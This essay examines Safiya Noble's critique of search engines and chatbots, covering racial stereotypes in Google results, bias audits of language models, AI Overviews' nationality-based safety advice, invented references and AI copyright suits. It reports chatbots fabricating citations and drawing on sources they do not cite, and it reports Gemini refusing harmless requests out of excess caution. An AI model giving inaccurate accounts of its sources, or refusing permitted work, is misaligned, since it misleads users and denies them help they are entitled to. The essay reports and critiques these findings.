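# Safiya Umoja Noble's critique of generative AI and large language models

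## What did Noble find in search engines, and what does she say carries over to chatbots?

Safiya Umoja Noble is an American internet scholar and professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). She spent twelve years in marketing and advertising, much of it selling brands to Black and Latino consumers, before she trained in library and information science at the University of Illinois. In her 2018 book *Algorithms of Oppression*, she argued that Google's search results degraded Black women and girls, and that Google's advertising business helped explain why. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, she has extended the argument to generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other material in response to a request. She has made most of this later argument in interviews and talks, where her reasoning is looser than in the book.

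### The search study

In 2009 a colleague, André Brock, suggested that Noble search Google for "black girls". Two years later she searched for the words again while looking for activities to do with her stepdaughter and the girl's cousins. In *A Society, Searching*, the first chapter of the book, Noble (2018) recalls a results page "filled with porn". She had expected the Black feminist books and videos on her laptop to influence Google's results, but they had not.

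She then searched systematically, combining the racial and ethnic categories of the US census with "girls", "boys", "women" and "men". On My Robot Teacher, a podcast about AI in education, she said in 2025 that about 80% of the first page for "black girls" had been pornography. "Latina girls" and "Asian girls" also brought up pornography, while "white girls" brought up dresses and the colour white. The pornography appeared without "porn" or "sex" in the query. In the chapter, Noble reproduces the results page of 18 September 2011 but gives no percentage.

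Her explanation begins with how Google ranks pages. Its founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, borrowed from the study of academic citations the idea that a page is probably important if many others link to it. Noble objects that a scholarly citation comes after peer review, whereas anyone can add a link for any reason. At best, links measure how much attention a page gets, and people with money can manufacture that attention.

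They can do it in two ways. Through AdWords, Google's advertising system at the time, a company chose keywords, set a budget and paid Google whenever somebody clicked on its advertisement. Through search engine optimisation, a company rewrites its web pages and arranges links to them so that they rank higher in search results, without paying Google. The pornography industry was very good at search engine optimisation. In June 2024, Noble told Bender and Hanna (2024), in *AI Overviews and Google's AdTech Empire*, that searches for "Filipina grandmas", for example, had long led to porn sites. Pornographers, with their vast networks of small sites, were trying to own every combination of keywords they could, and Filipina grandmothers were not writing web pages under that label.

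The final step in Noble's account is that users trust search results. She cites a 2012 Pew survey in which 73% of search users said most or all of what they found was accurate and trustworthy, while 62% did not know the difference between paid and unpaid results. A stereotype at the top of the page therefore looks to them like a fact, or at least like the popular view.

Most of this chain is plausible, but one link is much weaker. Noble writes that results which do not look like advertising "are in fact influenced by the advertising algorithm". Google has long maintained that its search results and its advertising are separate. Her support includes a 2010 report by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, largely about Google favouring its own services such as YouTube and Maps. She also cites a warning that Google's founders, Brin and Page, wrote as students, that search engines funded by advertising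 would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". They were predicting this bias, though, and had not measured it. Her account doesn't really need the claim, because search engine optimisation and a shortage of competing pages could together have produced the results she saw.

### What Google fixed, and what the study can bear

By August 2012, after Noble had written about the problem in *Bitch* magazine, pornography no longer led the results for "black girls", though searches for Latina and Asian girls still returned it. The association lasted in Google's advertising tools until at least July 2020, when The Markup (2020) typed "Black girls" into Keyword Planner, which suggests search terms to advertisers. It got 435 suggestions. Google's own filter marked 203 of them as adult, and many of the others would also have led to pornography. "White girls" and "White boys" produced no suggestions.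 Google blocked such combinations after the reporters asked for comment, and said its filters had not worked as intended.

This test supports Noble by confirming that the link between Black girls and pornography appeared in more than one Google product and lasted eight years beyond the first fix. It also complicates her account, because ordinary search was sending people to groups such as Black Girls Code over those same years. If the advertising system determined the unpaid results, the two should have changed together. Noble would answer that Google manually kept them different, since she believes the company pushes embarrassing results down without changing the underlying algorithm. Google made no official statement about the 2012 fix, so outsiders can't determine whether she is right.

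LaToya Shambo, who runs the marketing firm Black Girl Digital, gave The Markup a different explanation. She said Google was reflecting what was on the web, and too few people were publishing other material about young Black women. Noble replied that there had been many Black communities online and that search engines "didn't quite seem to sync up with that". Both could be right, because a community can publish a great deal and still rank below an industry that employs specialists to win particular keywords.

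Noble acknowledges several of her method's limits. She calls the chapter a snapshot of search between 2009 and 2015, and says that she uses "only a handful of illustrative searches". In a January 2024 interview with Social Science Bites, *Safiya Noble on Search Engines* (2024), she said she had run "dozens and dozens"; presumably she ran dozens and printed a few. Through close reading, she can show that Google returned a degrading page for an innocent query and examine what such a page means to the people it describes, but not measure how often Google did so across all the queries people type. By the time of that interview, she said, "black girls" no longer brought up all the porn, and she credited the change to critics like herself, who do the companies' checking for them.

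### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A search engine points to pages that other people wrote. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes new text, which it learns to do by predicting existing text. Developers collect an enormous amount of text, called training data, and split it into words and parts of words. The program estimates which piece comes next in a passage, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the program's billions of internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next slightly more probable in future. Over trillions of pieces, those numbers come to capture grammar, many facts, and the habits of the people who wrote the text. If writers mostly mention a group in sexual contexts, the model becomes more likely to produce sexual words when that group comes up.

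In a second stage, called post-training, developers adjust the model to make preferred kinds of answer more likely, using rules they have written and people's ratings of sample answers. When a user asks a question, the model predicts one piece of text, adds it to the text so far, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Many chatbots can now also search the web first. The software fetches some pages and adds their text to the model's input before the model generates an answer.

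### What she says stays the same

In July 2023 Noble was still discussing AI as one broad category. In WYSO's *How AI could perpetuate racism, sexism and other biases in society*, an NPR interview, she described ChatGPT as predictive text with no experts sifting its output. When the interviewer asked for specific harms, she turned to criminal justice and to COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to offend again. She reasoned that heavy policing of a neighbourhood produces more arrests there, and that a program trained on arrest records will then rate the residents as riskier. A language model also learns from skewed data, so the comparison has some force. But a risk score rates a person for a judge to use, and we can't infer from findings about such scores what a chatbot will write.

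In January 2024, Noble told Social Science Bites that search engines index "everything from propaganda to evidence-based research" together, mixed with advertising. She wanted more search engines with narrower purposes, some of them curated by librarians and scholars. She treated ChatGPT as a new form of search and considered it a move in the wrong direction because it made sorting this material even harder.

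She put the same objection in terms of training data on My Robot Teacher in 2025. She did not want "all the subreddits" (Reddit's discussion boards) stacked up against peer-reviewed research inside one model. Scholarship has publishers, reviewers and librarians who check one another, she said, and a chatbot user can't see any of those checks. This fairly describes what the user sees, but it is less exact about what happens inside the model, because developers filter their data, can give some sources more weight than others, and use post-training to favour some kinds of answer. The user has little means of inspecting these choices about quality.

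Noble's criticism that technology companies shift blame to users also carries over from search engines to chatbots. She recounts that when people complained about anti-Semitic results for the word "Jew", Google posted an explanation that encouraged them to search for "Jewish people" instead. In *The Questions For AI*, a late 2025 interview with Wakelee-Lynch for Loyola Marymount University's magazine, she described something similar in chatbots. A chatbot may now warn that a question leads to stereotyping, and in her view this excuses the designers, as though the discrimination came from the user. That seems too harsh as a general rule, because some questions do rest on a stereotype, and an answer that points this out is better than one that accepts it.

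Her other example in that interview was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to produce racist messages within a day or two of its release. Tay is a poor guide to current chatbots, which generally do not update themselves after each conversation. Developers decide later which conversations, if any, to use for training.

### What she says gets worse

In May 2024, Google released AI Overviews to users across the United States. These are summaries of search results, written by a language model and shown above the list of links, so they involve both of Noble's subjects, search engines and language models. She discussed them on 10 June with the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna.

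Noble had never liked ranked lists, and she told Bender and Hanna that no set of values could sensibly put two million pages in order. But a list at least shows that other pages exist, and long summaries were now pushing the links down towards "the center of the earth", especially on phones. A library can hold thousands of volumes that disagree about a single topic, but somebody who reads one summary may never learn that there was a disagreement. In February 2023, Chirag Shah of the University of Washington had already told Marketplace, in *Search engines powered by generative AI might be the next big thing*, that search results could become much narrower.

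Bender gave the best example. A humour site in Seattle had joked that Mount Rainier was unlikely to erupt in anyone's lifetime, "except perhaps at the very end". Google's summary presented the joke as the finding of a 2022 study by a state geologist. In a list of links, readers would have seen the site's name and might have noticed that it was a joke.

Google gave a different account in the posts that Bender and Hanna read out. It said that people were visiting a greater diversity of websites, and that links inside an Overview drew more clicks than the same pages would have drawn as ordinary listings. Both statements could be true even if many users stop at the summary. Noble had not been able to test the feature herself, because she could not get it to work with any of the several email addresses she tried. That morning she had instead gone back to Google's suggested searches, where "why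 are black women" now produced "so fertile" and "so good at singing". She based her remarks about Overviews on how search works and on other people's examples.

Second, Noble argues that chatbots make misplaced trust worse. Most questions people ask a search engine are trivial, such as where to find pizza nearby, and it usually gets them right. In January 2024, she argued that this teaches people to rely on it for questions about society too. In late 2025, she extended the argument to chatbots, telling Wakelee-Lynch that a humanlike voice, with no ranked alternatives beside it, comes across as the best of everything humanity knows. The psychology is quite believable, but the survey figures she usually cites are about search engines, and they show that trust is high, not that easy questions produced it.

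### Which parts of the mechanism transfer

The advertising half of Noble's explanation does not apply unchanged to ChatGPT, because training a language model involves nothing like bidding for keywords. Advertisers don't pay to make one word follow another, and training has no results page where they could compete for the top position.

The supply of text does carry over to chatbots. An industry that floods the web with pages about Black girls affects the training data as well as the search rankings, and the volume of pages can affect the data even if they don't rank highly. Old books and films also carry stereotypes into the data. But developers can remove pornography before training and penalise slurs afterwards, so a model need not reproduce what Google showed in 2011. Experiments on the models themselves are needed to find out whether subtler stereotypes survive.

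Her point about repairs also applies to chatbots. She and Hanna described Google as fixing one embarrassing query after another, and post-training can work the same way if a company only trains away the answers that critics have found. But post-training can also change a model's behaviour on questions nobody has tried yet, which blocking a single search term cannot do.

AI Overviews are the exception, because they keep nearly all of the older search mechanism. Google said that an Overview shows only information backed up by top web results, so anything that raises a page's ranking also improves its chance of shaping the summary. Noble told Bender and Hanna that advertising technology set Gemini, Google's model, apart from ChatGPT. More precisely, the difference lies in the search results that Google feeds to the model, and any chatbot that searches the web before answering takes on some of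 the same weakness. Search engines and chatbots are also becoming harder to tell apart. WNYC's *Ask AI or just Google it?* reports that Google is merging AI and traditional search behind a redesigned search box.

Ads already appear beside generated answers. When Google launched Overviews, it said ads would continue to appear on the page in dedicated, labelled slots. Bender was worried about the summary itself, which has no such label even if money helped some of its source pages rank. A labelled ad next to a chatbot's answer gives the company a reason to keep people talking and to please its advertisers, but it doesn't change the training data. Payment that changed the wording of the answer would be far more serious, because it would bring back the part of Noble's 2018 explanation that otherwise doesn't apply to chatbots, and the reader would have no second result to compare.

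## Do current models repeat the stereotypes she found in search?

Noble thinks they do, mainly because of their training data. She argues that a model can't easily produce what its data lack, citing an image tool that failed to show Black doctors treating white patients. She also told Wakelee-Lynch that she objects to chatbot warnings that imply "you're asking a discriminatory question". Both complaints reflect her more general view that no technology is free of bias and that the useful question is what it is biased toward.

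On My Robot Teacher, Noble said that if she could rewrite parts of her 2018 book *Algorithms of Oppression*, she would be "much more explicit" that nobody can de-bias technology, and that trying is probably not worthwhile. She argues that decisions affecting people depend on context. Americans may frame a situation quite differently from people elsewhere, so engineers have no neutral setting to return a system to. She also says bias can be good, and mentions bias toward civil rights, human rights and fairness.

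Noble worries about old prejudice that has become too ordinary to notice. She traces the stereotype of Black women as hypersexual to the period when the transatlantic slave trade became illegal. Slaveholders could then enlarge their workforce only through the children of enslaved women, so it suited them to claim that Black women wanted many babies. Few people who see the stereotype in films today know where it came from. Sarah Senk, one of the podcast's hosts, pointed out that in post-training, a person paid to rate a model's answers may approve a racist trope because it looks familiar.

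### The missing doctors

The doctors example matches an experiment that Alenichev, Kingori and Grietens reported in *Reflections before the storm* (2023). They asked Midjourney, an image generator, for Black African doctors caring for suffering white children. It could draw Black doctors and suffering white children separately, but when they asked for both together, it almost always made the children Black. Alenichev told NPR that the doctors were white in about 22 of more than 350 images.

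So the data contained both parts of the picture but presumably few examples of the two together. Image generators of that period often gave features to the wrong figure, whatever the subject, so part of the failure may have been unrelated to race. But random mix-ups should also have produced many white doctors, and there were few. The errors mostly resembled the familiar charity photograph of a sick African child.

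Six months later, Google showed that a company can push a model the other way. In February 2024, users of its Gemini chatbot asked for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 and got Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Gemini also drew America's founders as people of colour. On 22 February, Google stopped it from generating images of people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive then in charge of search, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong* (2024) that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He said the model had also become far more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests. Google began restoring the feature that August.

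Photographs of Black soldiers in Nazi uniform must be extremely rare in any training data, yet Gemini generated images of such soldiers without being asked to. So Noble's claim holds only with the qualifier "easily." Training data determines what a model tends to produce by default, but developers can override that tendency, sometimes clumsily.

### Prejudice without the slurs

Early language models produced overt stereotypes. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) gave GPT-3 the opening "Two Muslims walked into a" one hundred times, and 66 of the continuations involved violence. Prompts naming other religions led to violent continuations far less often. Post-training has since made such output much less common, but the people who rate sample answers can only mark down the stereotypes they notice, in answers to prompts that somebody thought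 to include.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models associate dialect with racial stereotypes. They rewrote tweets from African American English into standard American English, so that "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". Then, without mentioning race in any prompt, they measured which adjectives models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 associated with the writer of each version. The leading adjectives for writers of African American English included "dirty", "lazy" and "stupid", and the associations were more negative than any stereotypes of Black people that psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933. When asked directly about Black people, the newer models gave mostly flattering adjectives.

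The researchers also invented criminal trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said. The models convicted 68.7% of dialect speakers and 62.1% of the others. In murder cases, they sentenced 27.7% of dialect speakers and 22.8% of the others to death. Training on human ratings had improved the models' open answers without removing their hidden associations, so the difference between the two grew. These results strongly support Noble's view that prejudice can become hard to detect. However, hardly anyone asks a chatbot to sentence a stranger based on one tweet, and the results are now dated because the newest model tested was GPT-4.

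A more recent study, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), is closer to her original subject because it starts with pictures on the web. The researchers analysed 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, YouTube and other sites. Across 3,495 occupations and social roles, women appeared younger than men, although US census figures show no systematic age difference in the workforce. In an experiment with 459 people, searching Google for images of occupations strengthened participants' assumptions about age and gender. The researchers then had ChatGPT write and score tens of thousands of résumés for 54 occupations. It made the women younger and less experienced, and gave older men better scores.

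Post-training could miss this distortion because it exists only in the average over many résumés, and a rater sees one or two answers at a time. A rater who reads one invented résumé for a 29-year-old woman has no reason to object.

### One résumé under two names

Researchers look for this kind of bias with an audit study, in which they change one detail and compare the model's answers. For example, a researcher might give a model each of 1,000 résumés twice, once under a name common among Black Americans and once under a name common among white Americans, and ask each time whether to invite the applicant for an interview. If the model answers yes for 400 résumés with Black-associated names and 350 with white-associated names, the interview rates are 40% and 35%, a gap of 5 percentage points in favour of the Black-associated names.

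Most of the résumés don't affect the gap, because they get the same answer under both names. If 80 get a yes only under the Black-associated name and 30 only under the white-associated one, the gap is (80 − 30) / 1,000, or 5 points again. Its standard error, the usual measure of how much it could vary by chance, is √(80 + 30 − 50²/1,000) / 1,000, or about 1 point. The underlying gap is therefore probably between 3 and 7 points, and chance is a poor explanation for the result.

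Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran audits of this type on GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open-weight models in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. In simple tests, telling the models not to discriminate kept the gaps small. They then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to pass only the top tenth of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12%, and any gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Instructions against discrimination no longer reliably removed these gaps. The models' written reasoning showed no sign that race or sex had influenced the decisions.

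Skewed data alone should have produced the opposite gap, which did appear in a different kind of software. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models that score how closely a résumé matches a job description but don't generate text. White-associated names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests, and women's names did so in only 11.1%. One possible explanation is that chatbots' post-training rewards favourable treatment of groups people often insult, and that this spills over into choices between applicants, but neither study proves it. For employers, these results mean the direction of the bias can depend on which kind of program screens the applications.

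Noble allows that bias toward justice can be good, but it is hard to count the chatbots' preference as an example. Nobody seems to have chosen it, applicants can't see it, and US employment law forbids selection by race, whichever race is favored.

### Stories about Schalk and Nompilo

Stories give a model far more room than a yes-or-no decision. For *Insidious by Design* (2026), two South African academics asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot to continue two openings between September 2025 and February 2026. One was about a person getting out of bed, and the other was about a person collecting a school-leaving certificate. They used twelve names suggesting different racial groups and sexes, which gave 96 stories, nearly all from the free versions of the chatbots.

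None of the stories contained slurs. Characters with Black African names tended to live in townships or on the edges of cities, with little money and with relatives who had made sacrifices for them. A character with the Afrikaner name Schalk got a bursary to study engineering and a timetable for the coming year. The stories focused on women's feelings and families and on men's plans. In the stories about Black men, the father was often dead or missing.

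The pattern is believable, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers give no counts, even of missing fathers, which would have been easy to count. Some of their most striking contrasts also seem to compare stories with different openings. Schalk's timetable starts with a family celebration and a call to thank his teachers, so he has presumably just collected his certificate, while Mthokozisi, the Black character he is compared with, is straightening his sheets. Getting exam results is more of a reason to plan the year than getting out of bed, regardless of the character's name. A fair comparison would keep the opening fixed, hide the names from the people judging the stories, and count how many characters have a plan.

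Talking to Wakelee-Lynch, Noble also applied W. E. B. Du Bois's idea of double consciousness, of knowing who you are while living in a society that sees somebody else, to the way data represent people. One of the twelve names, Sioux McKenna, belongs to a real education researcher in South Africa, and her case is a small example of this. Without information about her, ChatGPT gave the character a flat overlooking Central Park and a mysterious man. When McKenna logged in as herself, the character was a researcher in Makhanda drinking rooibos tea. McKenna's name is English-sounding and white, so the example shows that models can also replace people with flattering stock characters.

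The same study has the best evidence on disclaimers. The researchers asked each chatbot four questions about economic development. ChatGPT noted that "underdeveloped" is a problematic term and then used it throughout its answer. All four chatbots opened with a similar caveat about the difference between the developed and underdeveloped worlds and then set out the standard contrast, which the question had asked for in those words. But none of the answers mentioned Walter Rodney's well-known argument that colonial extraction caused underdevelopment. Noble objects that a warning shifts blame to the user. Here the warning instead made a conventional answer look as though it had already dealt with the criticism, which is perhaps worse.

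Rodney's work is surely in the training data, and the researchers acknowledge that chatbots can write about African thinkers when asked. Users can still miss an idea that is in the data if it is so rare that it doesn't come up unprompted.

### "I'm alone with an Algerian"

In August 2026, Google's AI Overviews produced overt stereotypes. On 20 August, Tangermann and Christian followed up a Reddit user's discovery by searching for "I'm alone with an African" (*Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice"*, 2026). The Overview's advice was to lock the door, move to a safe space and call emergency services if they felt unsafe, with the caveat that being alone with another person is a concern only if you feel threatened. They got similar advice for an Indian and for people from many other countries.

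Without a comparison, this would show only that the software is cautious, since it might give the same warning about anyone. Other people soon supplied comparisons. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query* (2026), Bhaskar Mitra, who researches search systems, wrote that he got the alarming answer for "am alone with a muslim" but not when he used "christian" or "hindu". In France, the comedian Alicia C'est Tout filmed herself trying queries about an Italian and an Algerian. According to Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude*, the answer about the Italian told her to enjoy the Italian charm and to trust her intuition if she felt unsafe, while the answer about the Algerian included the police number by its second sentence.

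The newspaper *Charente Libre* published the fullest set of answers in *Avec un Marocain, Google conseille la police* (Sébastien A., 2026). The newspaper tested AI Mode, Google's conversational search, which is separate from Overviews. It entered the sentence "I am alone with a ...", in a form that marks the speaker as a woman, and changed only the man's origin.

| Man's origin | What AI Mode returned |
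|---|---|
| Moroccan | A question about whether she felt threatened, with police, emergency and domestic-violence numbers |
| Algerian | Advice to find a lit place or an open shop and alert someone close, with emergency numbers |
| Nigerian | Advice to reach a public place or a room that locks, and not to share bank details, money or identity papers |
| Mexican | A question about whether the situation was romantic, friendly or professional |
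| Spanish | Help with conversation or flirting, and a Spanish sentence offering a coffee or a beer |
| Salvadoran | "An excellent opportunity" to discover another culture, with volcanoes as a topic |
| French | A romantic encounter or a first date |
| Corsican | The possibility that she meant a breed of Corsican dog |

The Nigerian answer is the most telling. The user's sentence contained no stereotype, so nobody could say the user had asked a discriminatory question. It also didn't mention money, so the warning about bank details must have come from the word "Nigerian" and its long association with email fraud.

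These tests don't show how often such answers appeared. Mitra notes that results almost certainly vary with place, time and user, and that Google may be choosing at random among possible answers. The GPT-3 researchers ran their sentence a hundred times for this reason, while the newspaper's table has one reported answer for each origin. People also tend to share the worst screenshots. Still, different users in two languages found the same kind of difference, which makes a fluke unlikely.

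Google's search rankings can't be the whole cause either. Saliou repeated the test on Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, and each seemed, to varying degrees, to favour the Western nationalities she tried over several African ones. All three presented "gitans", a French word for Roma people, as dangerous.

According to Le Fil IA's *Gemini est-elle raciste… ou simplement moins hypocrite que nous ?* (2026), Google acknowledged on 20 August that results for this type of search were not what they should be, and promised corrections. A few days later, the same queries brought neutral answers that asked for more context. Le Fil IA is a French site that publishes machine-written articles without a human reading them first, so its details need some caution, but Fraga (2026), in *Google corrige busca com IA*, also reports a correction. The correction does not seem to have reached every query. Saliou dates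 the comedian's discovery to 23 August, three days after Google's statement. On 2 October, Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) reported that Overviews still suggested having a pleasant time with a Belarusian, but assessing the threat and going to a crowded place with an Avar, a member of a people from the Russian Caucasus. Life.ru receives Russian state funding, and other outlets would need to repeat its test to confirm the result. If it is right, Google was again fixing the examples that had embarrassed it, as Noble says it did with search.

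Le Fil IA also offers the defence that Gemini had simply repeated French crime statistics without the tact people use in company. Foreigners make up about 9% of France's residents and 33% of suspects in violent thefts without a weapon. But "foreigners" includes Italians and Spaniards as well as Algerians and Moroccans, so the figure can't explain why Google treated these nationalities differently. A woman also can't judge from a group's share of suspects how likely the man beside her is to hurt her. That depends on the proportion of the group who commit such crimes, which is very small.

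### Biased toward what?

Noble's question applies to all of these results, whether they show suppressed stereotypes, surviving ones or overcorrection. The dialect test showed a contemptuous bias against Black speakers, the résumé audit showed a bias in favor of Black and female applicants, and Gemini's pictures were biased toward diversity even where it falsified history.

Noble's account is much less good at predicting which biases will turn up. Its emphasis on inherited prejudice would lead a reader to expect the dialect result and the August answers, but it gives no reason to expect chatbots to prefer Black applicants. Explaining that preference requires knowing what the developer rewarded in post-training, and companies publish little about it. Noble could fairly reply that these are human choices too, and that human choices were always her subject. But then the long history of racism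 is only one of several causes, and somebody has to measure the outcome before deciding whom the system harms.

Her claim that nobody can de-bias technology also depends on what de-biasing means. Karvonen and Marks found patterns in the models' internal numbers that corresponded to race and sex, and neutralised them. In the open-weight models they could edit, the gap in interview rates usually fell below 1% and always below 2.5%. This is de-biasing in a narrow and useful sense. It was possible because most people can agree that the same résumé should get the same answer whatever name is on it.

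A request for a picture of "a doctor" has no such target. The picture could reflect the doctors of one country or of the whole world, or give every group an equal chance of appearing, and each choice favours somebody. Noble is right that engineers cannot settle this by removing bias. But she goes too far in calling the whole effort probably not worthwhile, because an applicant rejected over their name would gain a good deal from it.

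## What does she say chatbots hide, and is she right?

Noble says a chatbot's fluent answer hides the writing behind it, the people who did the unpleasant work, and the water, power and clean air it used up. Her case is strong on sources and data workers, but her figure for the water a single prompt uses is wrong, probably by a factor of thousands.

### Invented references

Noble and her colleagues began testing ChatGPT within a day of its release. She told My Robot Teacher that she typed in questions about her own field and got back references to works that did not exist. The listed co-authors sounded like people in the field, but she knew that some of them didn't like each other. She pointed out that her students would have had no way of noticing.

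A language model can do this because references list names, a year, a title and a journal in a predictable order. The model can continue that pattern convincingly without looking anything up.

Early measurements support her. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) describes the first careful test. Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Many of the fakes attached real researchers' names to invented titles, much as Noble had seen.

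Naser then tested ten newer models without web search and checked 69,557 references against three scholarly databases. The share he classed as fabricated ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, up from 48.8% for the previous version of Haiku. These figures are probably a little high, because a second check of 75 supposed fakes found that eight were real. He also tested mostly small, cheap models, and many people now use chatbots that can search the web.

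Models also seem to invent references most often where the published record is thinnest, so people studying neglected subjects get the worst help. Noble could make more of this pattern. According to Naser, one group found that GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28–29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Another group found rates above 80% when prompts mentioned lower-income countries.

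Fabricated references have also reached the scholarly literature. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some real references fail to match a database because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only failures above the rate before chatbots. They estimated that four collections of papers contained 146,932 invented references in 2025, between 0.2% and 1.9% of the total depending on the collection.

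The same study challenges Noble's faith in peer review. The researchers followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Editors and reviewers evidently don't look up every reference. On the other hand, the real people named in invented references had 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references, and they more often had male names. The researchers call the gender result suggestive. If it holds, the invented references give more credit to people who already receive plenty.

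### What a link adds

A chatbot that searches the web can attach links to its answer, which meets part of Noble's objection. A reader can open the page and see who published it.

The links have become fairly reliable. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that 3–13% of the web addresses cited by ten models had probably never existed, since they neither opened nor appeared in the Internet Archive. Giving three models a tool for checking addresses reduced dead links to below 1%. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 171,264 conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran their own tests. They found that only 1–2% of the cited links were invented.

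But a chatbot can link to a real page that doesn't support its sentence. Amani and colleagues split the answers into separate claims and used AI judges to look for each claim in the pages the chatbot had retrieved. The judges agreed with human checkers 93% of the time. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims came from pages that the chatbot had retrieved but never cited, so it was hiding sources it had used. Another 15–20% or more matched none of the retrieved pages, and these claims were also the least accurate.

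The choice of pages is just as hard to see. Noble had complained about "all the subreddits" being mixed with research. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube dominated the search results supplied to ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from those supplied to Claude. A user comparing two answers would have little reason to suspect this. The researchers also report that chatbots tend to cite more authoritative sites, but they measured authority by a website's popularity ranking. In her book, Noble criticized Google for treating popularity as a sign of quality, and she could make the same objection here.

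Google's AI Overviews do better on this test but still fail it. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026. The sites the Overviews cited were more credible, on average, than the ordinary results on the same page, but nearly 30% of the cited sites didn't appear among those results. Of 98,020 claims in the Overviews, 4.1% conflicted with the cited pages and 7.0% had no support in the text the researchers could retrieve.

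The AI company Oumi found a much worse figure in an analysis that appears in The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). The share of correct Overviews whose links did not fully support the answer rose from 37% in October 2025 to 56% in February 2026. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Xu and colleagues counted single claims and Oumi counted whole answers. If each claim has an 11% chance of lacking support, and the failures are independent, an answer with seven claims has a 56% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.89⁷).

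Links let readers check an answer if they have the time. But readers still can't tell from a link whether a page was peer reviewed, or whether a librarian would trust its publisher. Noble said these safeguards are not "legible" in a language model, and that is still mostly true.

### Did the companies steal it?

When one of the podcast's hosts mentioned the idea that models are grown rather than built, Noble offered a blunter description that critics of the industry might give: "We steal all the information". American courts have agreed with part of that description.

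The main legal question is fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission. Judges consider factors such as whether the new use has a different purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. In 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled on a suit by authors against Anthropic, the company behind Claude. He held that companies may train on books they have legally bought, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). But he also found that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of books through pirate websites, as Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports.

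Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) gives the details. The settlement covers 482,460 works, and authors or publishers claimed 440,490 of them. After about $122 million in fees and costs, roughly $3,127 is left for each claimed work. By default, an author whose publishing contract is still running splits the payment equally with the publisher. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, so its share could come to about $21 million. Authors whose books had no registered copyright get nothing, even if Anthropic downloaded the books. Several appeals followed in August.

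The lawsuit also reduced the secrecy Noble complains about by producing a list of pirated works that authors could search for their own names. Few other training collections have become public this way.

Other rulings have favoured different sides. A judge ruled for Meta in a dispute over its alleged use of pirated books to train its Llama models. MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026) reports that Ta-Nehisi Coates and other authors asked the judge in June to authorise an appeal. On 29 September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, a defunct start-up that had used material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to build a rival research tool. The court held that copyright protects Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of points of law) and rejected Ross's fair use defence.

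The title of Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) gives the view of a rights-holders' group. In Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen replies that the judges misapplied the doctrine of merger, under which nobody can own a wording if there are only a few ways to express the idea. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges stressed this was not a generative AI case.

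A more direct answer may come from the authors' suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (Authors Guild, 2026) reports that both sides finished their written arguments on fair use in November 2026 and were waiting for a hearing. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) counts eight new AI copyright suits that month.

"Steal" is therefore a fair word for downloading pirated books, but so far it doesn't fit how the law treats training on purchased ones. Noble may not care much about the difference, since an author whose publisher sold one copy to an AI company has earned only a few dollars from it and still had no say in whether the book was used for training.

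### The people behind the answer

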